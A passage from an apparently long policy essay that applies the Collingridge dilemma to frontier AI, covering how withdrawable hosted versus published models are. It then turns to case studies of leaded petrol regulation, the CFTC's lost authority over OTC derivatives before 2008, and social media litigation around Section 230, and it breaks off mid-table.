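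Croy reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He argues that people can predict some effects of most technologies with some reliability, as they could for the electric car in 1990, after decades of experience with other cars. He would use that partial knowledge to decide how much flexibility to seek, and would develop new technologies slowly so that mistakes appear a few at a time. This is sensible advice, but it depends on people gaining that knowledge before they make a dangerous mistake.

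Liebert and Schmidt question three assumptions in the Collingridge dilemma, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act. Collingridge did not say exactly what he meant by "early" and "late". He also wrote as if technology were controlled from outside, by people such as politicians, although researchers shape it from within. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so Liebert and Schmidt think society can debate those purposes before anyone knows the effects. They do not believe this removes the dilemma completely.

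Their point about insiders is more useful for frontier models, because a developer can see and alter a model months before an official knows it exists. The point about purposes helps less, because a model intended as an office assistant may turn out to be good at breaking into computers.

Genus and Stirling object instead that Collingridge did not explain who should do the correcting. He wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto, but he gave no method for deciding which groups a technology affects or for helping weaker groups be heard. They also see a conflict between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which call for large and urgent changes. They reply on his behalf that small steps can add up, but admit that the tension remains. Their review does not test whether societies that followed his ideas did better.

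In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to looking for any solution to the dilemma, because he thinks looking for one means treating the future as something people can design. That criticism applies more to forecasters than to Collingridge, who expected the future to surprise everyone.

### Hosted models, published weights and models inside other firms' systems

Writers on AI usually argue that it makes the dilemma worse. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out that developers continuously release AI into critical services, where people may notice the harm only after much of it has happened. They argue that once welfare offices or lenders have built an automated system into their work, it resists correction and becomes "too late to fix". Their own example of a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud is an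 exception. In 2020 a court ruled that the system violated human rights, partly because it was not transparent. The court could rule against an entrenched system because it belonged to one government and had identifiable victims.

Eguiluz and colleagues defend the EU's AI Act as an answer to the dilemma. They praise its "sandboxes", in which developers try out systems under official supervision before selling them, and which authorities can suspend if serious risks appear. In Collingridge's terms, mistakes found in a sandbox are easy to correct because few people depend on the system yet. Sandboxes do not help with mistakes that appear only after wide use.

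Shen adds in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments reproduce the dilemma in their own policies. States that see AI as a contest write rules to gain an advantage over rivals, and often justify them with a loose idea of national security. The rules then focus less on reducing risk, and regulators in different countries learn less from one another. Shen's argument extends Collingridge's worry about competition to the governments that are supposed to correct the technology.

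There may be no single answer to whether "AI" is already entrenched, however. Parson's article lists it among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities, which means a rule aimed at the name can catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. How easily anyone can undo a model's release depends heavily on how the developer released it.

A hosted model runs on computers that its owner controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The owner can watch for misuse, correct the model or switch it off for everyone within hours. This control makes the model highly corrigible in one respect, and a court order addressed to the owner would work. But the owner may not want to switch it off. Frontier models need a great deal of capital and specialised data centres, two of Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology, and a company that has spent billions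 of dollars on a model will be slow to conclude that it was a mistake. If someone stole a copy of the model, the owner couldn't switch that copy off.

Published weights are far harder to take back. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. A regulator can order the developer to take down the file, but this does not affect copies on other people's machines. The developer cannot see what people do with those copies, and users can keep running the old version after the developer releases one with an added safeguard.

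Publishing a model does have advantages that Collingridge would have recognised. Outside researchers can examine it and may find faults that its developer missed. Customers with their own copy do not depend on one supplier, who might raise prices or close down, and Collingridge wanted societies to avoid relying on a single source. His advice to keep options open therefore supports publication when the likely mistake is dependence on a bad supplier, but counts against it when the likely mistake is releasing a dangerous ability. The dangerous ability matters more for the question of catastrophe, because a customer can eventually find another supplier.

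A developer can host a model for a year and then publish it, with a year's evidence about how people misuse it, but it cannot go back to hosting alone after publishing. When the dangers are uncertain, hosting first is therefore the more corrigible choice, though it delays the benefits of publication and leaves the decision with one company in the meantime.

An AI model built into other organisations' systems can become hard to withdraw even if its owner can still switch it off. Suppose a hospital's software sends patients' notes to a hosted model, which sorts urgent cases from routine ones. If the model is switched off, the hospital may have nobody trained to do the sorting. If thousands of organisations rely on the model in this way, an official who suspects a danger has to weigh it against the certain harm of cutting them all off at once. Through this ordinary entrenchment, a model that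 was easy to withdraw in its first month can become one that no official dares to withdraw in its third year.

Regulators could slow this process without predicting any particular danger. They could require hospitals and other essential services to keep a second supplier, or to practise working without the model, just as they practise for power cuts. Both precautions cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and Collingridge expected flexibility to cost money in this way.

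The ability to turn a model off instantly meets only part of Collingridge's test, because a corrigible mistake must also do little damage before people correct it. If a hosted model helped someone release a deadly virus, the virus would keep spreading even if the owner turned the model off that afternoon. Withdrawing a model protects people from harms that build up over many uses, but it can prevent harm from a single use only if someone recognises the danger beforehand.

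## The regulation of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol tests the second of the four steps, in which someone with authority learns of a warning and accepts it. American officials heard an accurate warning in 1925, two years after the fuel went on sale, and drivers could still buy it 70 years later.

### The warning of 1925

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engine knock, the rattle that occurs when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. This let manufacturers build engines that compressed the fuel harder and ran more efficiently. Standard Oil and General Motors introduced leaded petrol in 1923, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*.

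In 1924 workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill with a sudden brain disease. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the medical evidence, reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Production paused briefly, then resumed. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recount in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* that the lead industry blamed the victims for careless work. Both men worked for the EPA in the early 1970s and drafted the rule that eventually cut the lead in petrol, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

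In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who expected the harm to grow gradually, warned that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech, in which he also asked whether the government would listen to scientists or put profit first. Henderson testified at a conference on the additive that the US Surgeon General held that May. In 1926 a committee of experts reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban.

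The workers' deaths at Bayway drew most of the reaction that people might expect after an early accident. The story reached the front pages, production stopped for a while and the government held an inquiry. But the dead men had handled the concentrated additive, and nobody could tell from their deaths whether exhaust fumes would harm a child over ten years.

### Why the warning had no effect for 45 years

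Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's designated spokesman, answered critics like Henderson by drawing a sharp line between conjecture and hard facts about harm. In practice, critics had to supply the facts before anyone would stop selling leaded petrol. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces this reply to 1925 and argues that it led to a system in which the lead industry regulated itself voluntarily.

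Kehoe's demand was ordinary caution for a scientist deciding what to believe, but using it to decide what could be sold gave the manufacturers the benefit of every doubt. A drug company has to keep a medicine off the market until it can show that the medicine is safe, whereas a fuel company that knew equally little about its product could go on selling it. The rule also had no deadline, so sales could continue for as long as the research was inconclusive.

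The industry paid for most of that research. Kehoe ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the lead companies had founded. Bridbord and Hanson add that the industry could stop scientists from publishing without its approval, and that the vast majority of relevant studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. Bridbord and Hanson had fought the industry themselves, but the judges who later reviewed their rule also wrote that the industry had refused for years to accept the growing evidence.

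Even honest researchers misjudged the baseline, because almost everyone they tested had lead in their blood and they took a certain amount to be natural. As late as 1976 a federal court repeated a National Academy of Sciences report's claim that everyone, including people who breathed almost no lead, carried between 10 and 40 micrograms of it per 100 grams of blood. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the level before industry at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre (a decilitre of blood weighs a little over 100 grams). On that estimate, the bottom of the court's range was about 600 times the natural level. Other estimates of the natural level are several times higher, but even by those, the people whom researchers treated as normal were heavily polluted.

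In 1965, most experts believed that natural and industrial sources contributed about equally to the lead people took in. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view that year. He argued that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and carried up to 100 times as much lead as people did before industry, according to Caltech's *Getting Lead Out*.

If he was right, critics could hardly meet Kehoe's standard while leaded petrol was on sale. Bridbord and Hanson point out that virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had no unpolluted children for comparison. They could identify the effects of lower levels only after the phase-out had begun. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says the first convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces IQ came in 1979, six years after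 the first federal limit.

### What ended it

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the newly created EPA power over any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and Congress clearly had lead in mind. Until then, according to Bridbord and Hanson, no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect people from environmental hazards. It was therefore no official's job to act on Henderson's warning for 45 years after he gave it.

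The same Act required cleaner exhausts, and carmakers chose to meet the limits with catalytic converters, which turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the converters, so carmakers now needed lead-free petrol, which the lead industry had argued for decades was unnecessary. The EPA therefore ordered its sale in January 1973, and the rule took effect on 1 July 1974, according to a ruling on the legal site Justia.

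Some people concluded that a separate health rule was unnecessary, because leaded petrol would disappear as drivers scrapped their old cars. The EPA still wanted a rule, to speed up the decline and to guard against a new engine that could meet the exhaust limits on leaded fuel. But catalytic converters would probably have forced most of the lead out of American petrol even if nobody had believed that it harmed children, so the case is weaker evidence that governments eventually heed sound warnings.

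The health rule barely survived. The government's health department opposed it, and its secretary wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. A lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Opponents warned that up to 50 refineries might close, but only one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule. During the oil shortage of 1973, senior officials told the two drafters that removing lead was politically impossible. The drafters credit John Sawhill, a budget official at the White House, with saving the rule by accepting their evidence.

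EPA officials thought Patterson was probably right, but they based their case on newer studies of lead in roadside dust. Patterson's work did not link particular amounts of lead in petrol to particular harms, and the industry had spent years attacking it, so a court might have struck down a rule that relied on it. After an environmental group sued, a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and in late 1973 the agency issued a rule cutting lead in steps over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

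### The 1976 ruling

The manufacturers sued, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down by two votes to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, and the reductions began.

The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered for the majority that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, and that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Officials could therefore act on a significant risk. They could also count lead from petrol on top of the lead people got from food and paint, without showing that petrol alone was dangerous. Wright added that waiting for certainty would often mean regulating only after the damage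 was done.

He held that the probability needed to justify a rule falls as the harm grows, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough. If a 10% chance of poisoning 1,000 people justifies a rule, a 1% chance of poisoning 10,000 should too. Taken further, this reasoning would let officials act on quite small chances of an enormous disaster.

But the judges were interpreting the wording of one statute. Wright contrasted it with another part of the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA list a pollutant only if it had an actual "adverse effect" on health. If Congress had used those words for fuel additives, the manufacturers would have had a much stronger case. The EPA also had to show a rational basis in evidence, and the majority noted that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction rather than an immediate stop. Even so, if one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the burden of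 proof would have returned to the critics.

### How much harm it did

The best-known estimate comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person.

The researchers used blood tests of 11,616 young children from national health surveys between 1976 and 2016. There were no such surveys before 1976, so they estimated blood lead levels back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted each generation into seven bands of exposure, multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss linked to that exposure in earlier studies of children in several countries, and added these up to estimate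 the total loss.

People born from 1966 to 1975 lost nearly six IQ points each on average. They made up 13% of the population in 2015 but accounted for about 29% of the lost points, and all of them were born after Patterson's paper was published.

The paper gives the total as 824,097,690, which is far more precise than the method allows. The total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although petrol was the largest from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The blood lead levels for the worst-affected generations are estimates, which assume that levels rose with petrol sales in the same way as they later fell. In other countries, levels rose and fell with sales by similar amounts at different times, which supports this assumption. The link with IQ comes from observational studies of children, some of whom were also poor, though animal studies also show that lead damages development.

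Other limits probably make the figure too low. One blood test cannot show how long a child was exposed, and the total leaves out people born before 1940 and everyone who had died by 2015. It also counts only IQ. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes later work by some of the same researchers that connects childhood lead exposure with mental illness and personality changes.

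### Where the 73 years went

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, according to KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022). The 73 years between the first sale and the ban divide roughly as follows among the four parts of regulatory lag.

| Lag | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1923 to the EPA's first proposal in February 1972 | 49 years |
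| Decision | February 1972 to the final rule in late 1973 | 2 years |
| Implementation | Late 1973 to the ban in 1996 | 22 years |
| Effect | Overlaps with implementation and continues today | Not counted in the 73 |

Recognising the danger took two thirds of the time. If Congress accepted the danger when it passed the 1970 Act, about a year would move from the first row to the second, which changes little. Writing the rule took less than three years, even counting from the EPA's first notice in January 1971, while the workplace standards that GAO studied took nearly eight years on average. A faster procedure would therefore have saved very little time.

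Implementation was slow partly because lawsuits took more than two years, and partly because of the entrenchment Collingridge described. Manufacturers had designed engine valves that relied on lead deposits for a seal, and owners of old cars feared that unleaded petrol would damage them. Peter Newman, who campaigned against leaded petrol, writes in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* that the additive maker Octel was still telling governments in the 1990s that only cars with converters should use unleaded petrol, a claim experts called "nonsense". He blames such lobbying and weak governments for the delay in other countries. Japan completed its phase-out first, in 1986, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling the fuel for road use in July 2021.

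The effect lag was short for children's blood lead, which fell almost in step with sales of leaded petrol in the late 1970s. It is longer for other harms, because lead remains in roadside dust and adults keep the damage they suffered as children. McFarland and colleagues expect that Americans alive in 2030 will still be missing about 709 million IQ points.

### What late control achieved

The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. Less lead in food and paint helped, but Bridbord and Hanson report that researchers attribute most of the fall to the phase-out of leaded petrol. Shanghai began its own phase-out in 1997, and within a year the share of its children above the same level dropped from 57.8% to 25.7%, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research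 to health policy*.

The harm from lead rises with the dose, most steeply at low doses. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. A partial cut in a heavily exposed child's blood lead therefore helps less than its size suggests, and removing the last of the lead matters most. But every reduction helped somebody, and children born after the ban escaped most of the harm.

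The main reason for caution in applying the case of leaded petrol to frontier models is that late regulation still helped. It came too late for someone born in 1970, but it protected children born afterwards, and there would be none after an extinction. Regulators could also see from falling blood lead levels that they were on the right track, but they might have no such evidence with a sudden catastrophe.

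Leaded petrol may also be too pessimistic a guide to whether regulators would recognise harm from AI, because lead poisoning is slow, and a sudden AI disaster short of extinction would be much harder to overlook. Historians remember leaded petrol because regulators failed so badly, so this one case cannot show how often officials reject a sound warning.

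## The regulation of over-the-counter derivatives

Financial derivatives had a regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), whereas for 45 years no American official had the job of acting on the warning about leaded petrol. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, asked whether the derivatives market needed stricter rules ten years before the financial crisis of 2008. Congress responded by taking away the agency's power to write them. The case tests the third of the four steps, in which officials act before the harm.

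### Contracts that let a seller owe more than it holds

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of oil or an interest rate. An airline might use one to fix next year's fuel bill. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where both sides have to deposit money against possible losses. In an over-the-counter trade, two firms negotiate the contract privately, and outsiders may never learn of it.

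A credit default swap is an over-the-counter contract that works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The buyer does not have to own the debt, so any number of people can insure the same loan or bond.

Suppose a firm with $1 billion of its own sells protection on $20 billion of mortgage bonds for 0.1% a year. It collects $20 million annually and, in a good year, pays nothing. If a tenth of the bonds become worthless, it owes $2 billion, twice what it holds. It may fail sooner, because many contracts require the seller to hand over collateral as the bonds lose value. A 6% fall in their price could bring demands for $1.2 billion before anyone defaulted.

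The usual measure of the market is notional value, the sum on which payments are calculated, but it overstates the risk. If two firms swap interest payments on $100 million, one paying 5% and the other 4.8%, the first owes the second $200,000 for the year and the $100 million never changes hands. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also publishes gross market value, the cost of replacing every contract at current prices. BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998* put this at 3.5% of notional value, and at about half that after offsetting what firms owed each other. Notional value is less misleading for credit default swaps, because a seller can owe most of it.

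*Deregulation* (Born, 2011) gives the total notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives for June 2008, and Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion* quotes the BIS figure for 2018.

| Date | Notional value | Gross market value |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | $70 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| June 2008 | $672.6 trillion | $35 trillion (peak for 2008) |
| June 2018 | $595 trillion | about $10 trillion |

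### How the regulator lost its power

Until the early 1990s, American law required most derivatives to trade on exchanges under the CFTC's supervision. In 1993 the CFTC, then led by the economist Wendy Gramm, exempted many private contracts between sophisticated firms from most of its rules, but not from its rules against fraud and manipulation.

Large losses soon followed. In May 1994 Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO (then the General Accounting Office), told Congress that American firms had lost hundreds of millions of dollars and that about 120 banks had put up more than $2 billion to help a German firm. Bowsher (1994), in *Financial Derivatives*, put the derivatives market at $12.1 trillion or more in notional value at the end of 1992, which is not directly comparable with the later BIS totals. He was more worried about concentration than size, because fifteen dealers handled much of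 the American over-the-counter business and traded heavily with one another. The sudden failure of one could endanger the rest and lead to a bailout at taxpayers' expense. He also pointed out that no federal agency oversaw the derivatives affiliates of insurance companies, whose business had been growing more than twice as fast as the banks', and in 2008 it was an insurance company that needed the largest rescue connected with derivatives.

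In *Financial Derivatives* (1994), GAO recommended federal safety rules for all the major dealers. Six securities firms instead agreed in 1995 to a voluntary framework, under which they estimated their risks with their own models and shared the results with regulators. On its tracking page for the report, GAO lists the main recommendation as not implemented and explains that voluntary action, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. Some people now propose that AI developers copy financial self-regulation.

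By 1998 Born thought the market had outgrown the 1993 exemption. On 7 May the CFTC published a concept release, which an agency uses to seek comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), asked about capital, record-keeping, reporting and central clearing. It said the agency had "no preconceived result in mind" and promised that any new restriction would apply only to contracts made afterwards.

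The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, objected the same day. In their *Joint Statement*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction. Their best argument, made by the SEC, was that the CFTC could regulate swaps comprehensively only by deciding that they were futures or commodity options. Because the law generally required futures to trade on exchanges, that decision might have made existing private contracts unenforceable, and a firm that had lost money on one could have refused to pay. The CFTC had tried to prevent this by leaving its exemptions in force, but the Treasury still thought the release had harmed "an otherwise thriving market".

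Congress could have removed the legal doubt by declaring existing contracts valid without changing the CFTC's powers. The Treasury instead drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, given to a Senate committee in July, Born (1998) objected to the bill. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that regulating private contracts between professionals was "unnecessary" beyond the supervision of dealers under banking and securities law.

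In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund, nearly collapsed. With less than $5 billion of capital, it had built up $1.25 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives, about 250 times as much. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system, and organised a rescue by 14 of the firms that had traded with it. In October Congress passed a moratorium on new CFTC rules for these derivatives.

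Two congressional committee chairmen cited the fund's near collapse when they asked the President's Working Group, a panel of financial regulators, to study the market. A U.S. Senate hearing record describes the group's findings as unanimous. Born left the CFTC in 1999. In December 2000 Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed the CFTC's jurisdiction over the over-the-counter market. The Act also overrode state laws on gaming and on "bucket shops", firms that take bets on prices. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), the deregulation also prevented state insurance regulators from controlling the sale of credit default swaps.

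Slow rulemaking cannot explain this outcome. If the CFTC had started a rule in May 1998 and taken as long as the average American workplace safety standard takes, it would have finished in early 2006, more than two years before the worst of the crisis. That might have been too late for many contracts, but the agency never had that much time.

The case also complicates the second step, because several officials had authority and disagreed. Born took the risk seriously enough to reopen the question, but more powerful officials thought her inquiry was the greater danger. A warning that convinces one regulator may achieve nothing if other officials persuade the legislature to overrule her.

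### AIG's rescue and the law of 2010

American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. It set aside no capital for them and did not hedge, because it believed it would never have to pay. When house prices fell, buyers demanded collateral AIG could not provide. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

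After the Act of 2000, one federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, still supervised the whole AIG group. The agency, which its former director later compared to "a gnat on an elephant", mainly oversaw savings banks and did not understand the business.

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the CFTC and the SEC power over swaps again and required many standard contracts to go through central clearing. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and collects collateral from both, so a seller cannot promise more than it can pay without anyone noticing. Congress left much of the detail to the agencies, and in 2011 Born was still urging them to write the rules, while Greenspan and parts of the industry warned against some of those rules. Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, objected that Congress had legislated too early, before its own inquiry had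 explained the crisis.

By mid-2013 clearing had grown enough to distort the statistics, because a cleared trade counts as two contracts, according to the BIS as quoted by the financial news site InvestMacro. Five years later dealers cleared about 76% of interest rate derivatives but only 54% of credit default swaps, the kind of derivative that had ruined AIG. The new system was still incomplete eight years after the Act and 24 years after GAO had asked for one. However, some contracts are too unusual to clear, so a share below 100% does not prove that regulators were slow.

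### Whether earlier regulation would have prevented the crisis

Congress set up a ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, with Born among its members, and it split over the causes. The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the Act of 2000 was "a key turning point". It identified three ways in which derivatives had contributed:

- Credit default swaps reassured investors in mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans.
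- Swaps also made synthetic securities possible. These were bets on mortgages rather than claims on them, so investors could lose money several times over on the same loans.
- AIG's obligations, and millions of contracts that nobody outside could see, spread panic once prices fell.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, blamed the financial crisis on a credit bubble, bad mortgages and badly managed firms that had bet on housing with too little capital. They pointed out that at 35 times leverage, a 3% fall in the value of a firm's assets wipes it out. They found that derivatives unrelated to credit, which made up most of the market, had not contributed meaningfully. They also treated synthetic securities as zero-sum, since every loss on one was somebody else's gain. The gains and losses do cancel out, but if a heavily indebted bank fails because of its losses,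 that also hurts people who never placed a bet.

Their best evidence is that large banks also failed in Britain, Germany, Spain and several other European countries, some of which regulated banks more strictly. The comparison is imperfect because some German banks had bought American housing risk, but Britain, Ireland and Spain had their own housing bubbles, which an American law about derivatives cannot explain.

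Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed American housing policy, which he thought had produced 27 million risky loans. According to HousingWire, he wrote that without this policy the crisis "would never have occurred". The majority disagreed, finding that the government's affordable housing goals had contributed only marginally to the risky lending of the two big state-sponsored mortgage firms. Greenspan said during the crisis that regulating derivatives would not have prevented it, according to a press account republished by IATP, an American policy institute. Both he and Born, who took the other side, were defending their own records.

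How much Born's rules could have achieved depends on which of these explanations is right. If the majority is right, a requirement to hold capital against swaps would have weakened the mortgage boom and limited the panic. Hennessey and colleagues agree that the government rescued AIG because of its swaps. On their account, such a requirement might have saved AIG, but dozens of other firms would still have lost heavily on housing. If Wallison is right, the rules would have made little difference.

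The evidence best supports a narrow claim. If AIG had been forced to hold reserves, it would have sold less protection or been better able to pay, and taxpayers would probably have faced a smaller bill. There is much weaker support for the broader claim that regulating derivatives would have averted the crisis. The majority itself weakened that claim by finding that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The SEC, for example, could have required the investment banks to hold more capital, but did not. The CFTC might also have left its power unused if it had kept it.

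Nobody in 1998 could have described the danger exactly. The BIS divided that year's market into foreign exchange, interest rates, shares and commodities, with no category for credit default swaps. This is the information problem that Collingridge described. General capital and reporting requirements would have helped even without a precise forecast, because they limit what any seller can promise.

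### Why growth made the market harder to control

The over-the-counter derivatives market grew more than sevenfold in the seven and a half years to June 2008, doubling roughly every 32 months. Each new contract tied two firms together. In 2000, AIG's swaps could probably have been limited with little harm to anyone else, but by September 2008 officials did not dare let the company fail.

Few people could judge the risk, and many of those who could worked for the dealers. Bowsher's office had warned in 1994 that newcomers might know less than existing dealers. At AIG even senior managers did not know the terms of the swaps. Regulators often relied on the firms' own calculations. From 2004, for example, the SEC let the five largest investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their securities subsidiaries needed, and it expected capital charges to fall by about 40%. Within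 four and a half years one of the banks was bankrupt, two had sold themselves in an emergency and two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

Competition between jurisdictions also discouraged strict rules. The Treasury Department quoted the swap dealers' trade association as saying that earlier legal doubts had driven much of the business offshore. Firms could also choose among regulators at home, a freedom Greenspan had praised in 1994 as a check on excessive regulation. In 2006 the mortgage lender Countrywide chose the Office of Thrift Supervision partly because it was less intrusive than the Federal Reserve. But foreign rules can also lead to more supervision. The investment banks accepted SEC supervision mainly because the European Union required them to have a supervisor for the whole group, and the SEC offered the easier capital calculation as a further inducement.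 Born suspects they preferred the SEC to the Federal Reserve because they expected it to be more lenient.

Years without a disaster also made the market look safe. The seller in the example above earns $20 million a year whether its risk is small or enormous, so ten profitable years would not show how much risk it had taken. The Federal Reserve's general counsel recalled an attitude that there should be no regulation "unless there already is an identified problem", but the problem with derivatives became obvious only when sellers could not pay.

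The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management in September 1998 gave Congress a vivid warning, yet within weeks it voted to stop the regulator who had raised the alarm. The rescue may even have reassured people, since private firms paid for it and the system survived. This is a reason to doubt that AI accidents will serve as effective warning shots.

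## The regulation of social media by legislatures and courts

In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress took away much of the courts' power over websites, as it would take away a regulator's power over derivatives in 2000. For a long time, no agency approved social media products in advance, and few judges would hear American parents who blamed those products for harming their children. The parents' lawyers have since found a way to get these cases heard, which makes social media the best recent test of whether courts catch harms that regulators miss.

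### How Section 230 kept claims out of court

In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message that a user had posted. The judge regarded Prodigy as a publisher because it screened some messages, which gave other companies a reason to screen nothing. Congress removed this incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, even if the site removes material it finds objectionable.

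Judges read Section 230 broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected Kenneth Zeran's suit against America Online (AOL). Someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number, and he received death threats. The court held that AOL was not liable even if it knew about the posts and was slow to remove them. In 2008 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to the case of a girl who had joined MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18. A man she met through the site sexually assaulted her, and she argued that MySpace should have checked its users' ages. The court treated this as a complaint about publishing and rejected it.

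These rulings also kept information from the public. An American lawsuit that survives the opening motions usually leads to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A company that won on Section 230 at the start normally kept its documents private, so the courts could do little to help officials learn of a danger, which is the second of the four steps.

### From Facebook's start to the first laws

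Harvard students began using Facebook in February 2004, and in September 2006 the company opened it to anyone aged 13 or over. Most networks chose the same age because a 1998 federal privacy law required parents' consent before a company collected data from children under 13. But the networks generally accepted whatever birth date a child typed in. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) describes a plaintiff known as K.D.B., who said she started using YouTube at three and other platforms at about nine.

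*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use a social media platform and that more than a third say they do so almost constantly.

The best-known warning came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who gave internal documents to journalists and officials in 2021. One slide stated that Instagram, which Facebook owned, worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. The figure also relied on the girls' own reports. Even so, the company had been studying a possible harm that outsiders had little means of measuring.

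In May 2023 the US Surgeon General published an advisory, which has no legal force, on social media and young people's mental health. According to Barnes and colleagues, he concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether social media was sufficiently safe for children.

European legislators went further. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The UK passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the act's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. In the United States, all fifty states have introduced measures on children's access to social media and other platforms, according to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026), but many have run into legal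 obstacles or lost in court. American courts have imposed some controls on social media and blocked others, in some cases because judges ruled that the measures restricted free speech.

### Suing over the design instead of the content

A carmaker is liable for a defective design, such as a fuel tank that bursts in a minor collision, whoever was driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about an app. The parents of two young men, aged 17 and 20, who died in a speeding car had sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that let users display their speed on a photograph. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents were suing over Snap's own product, not over anything a user had published.

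Lawyers for young people who said they had become addicted to social media challenged features such as infinite scroll, which makes a feed endless, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes this as a way around Section 230. Plaintiffs also argued that the companies had failed to warn users of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

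The first of these addiction cases to reach a jury was brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had used social media compulsively as a small child. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial in Los Angeles. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of each and YouTube for the rest.

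A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for harm to children. The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the state had sued under its consumer protection laws, which gave it another way to win a verdict.

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Amount |
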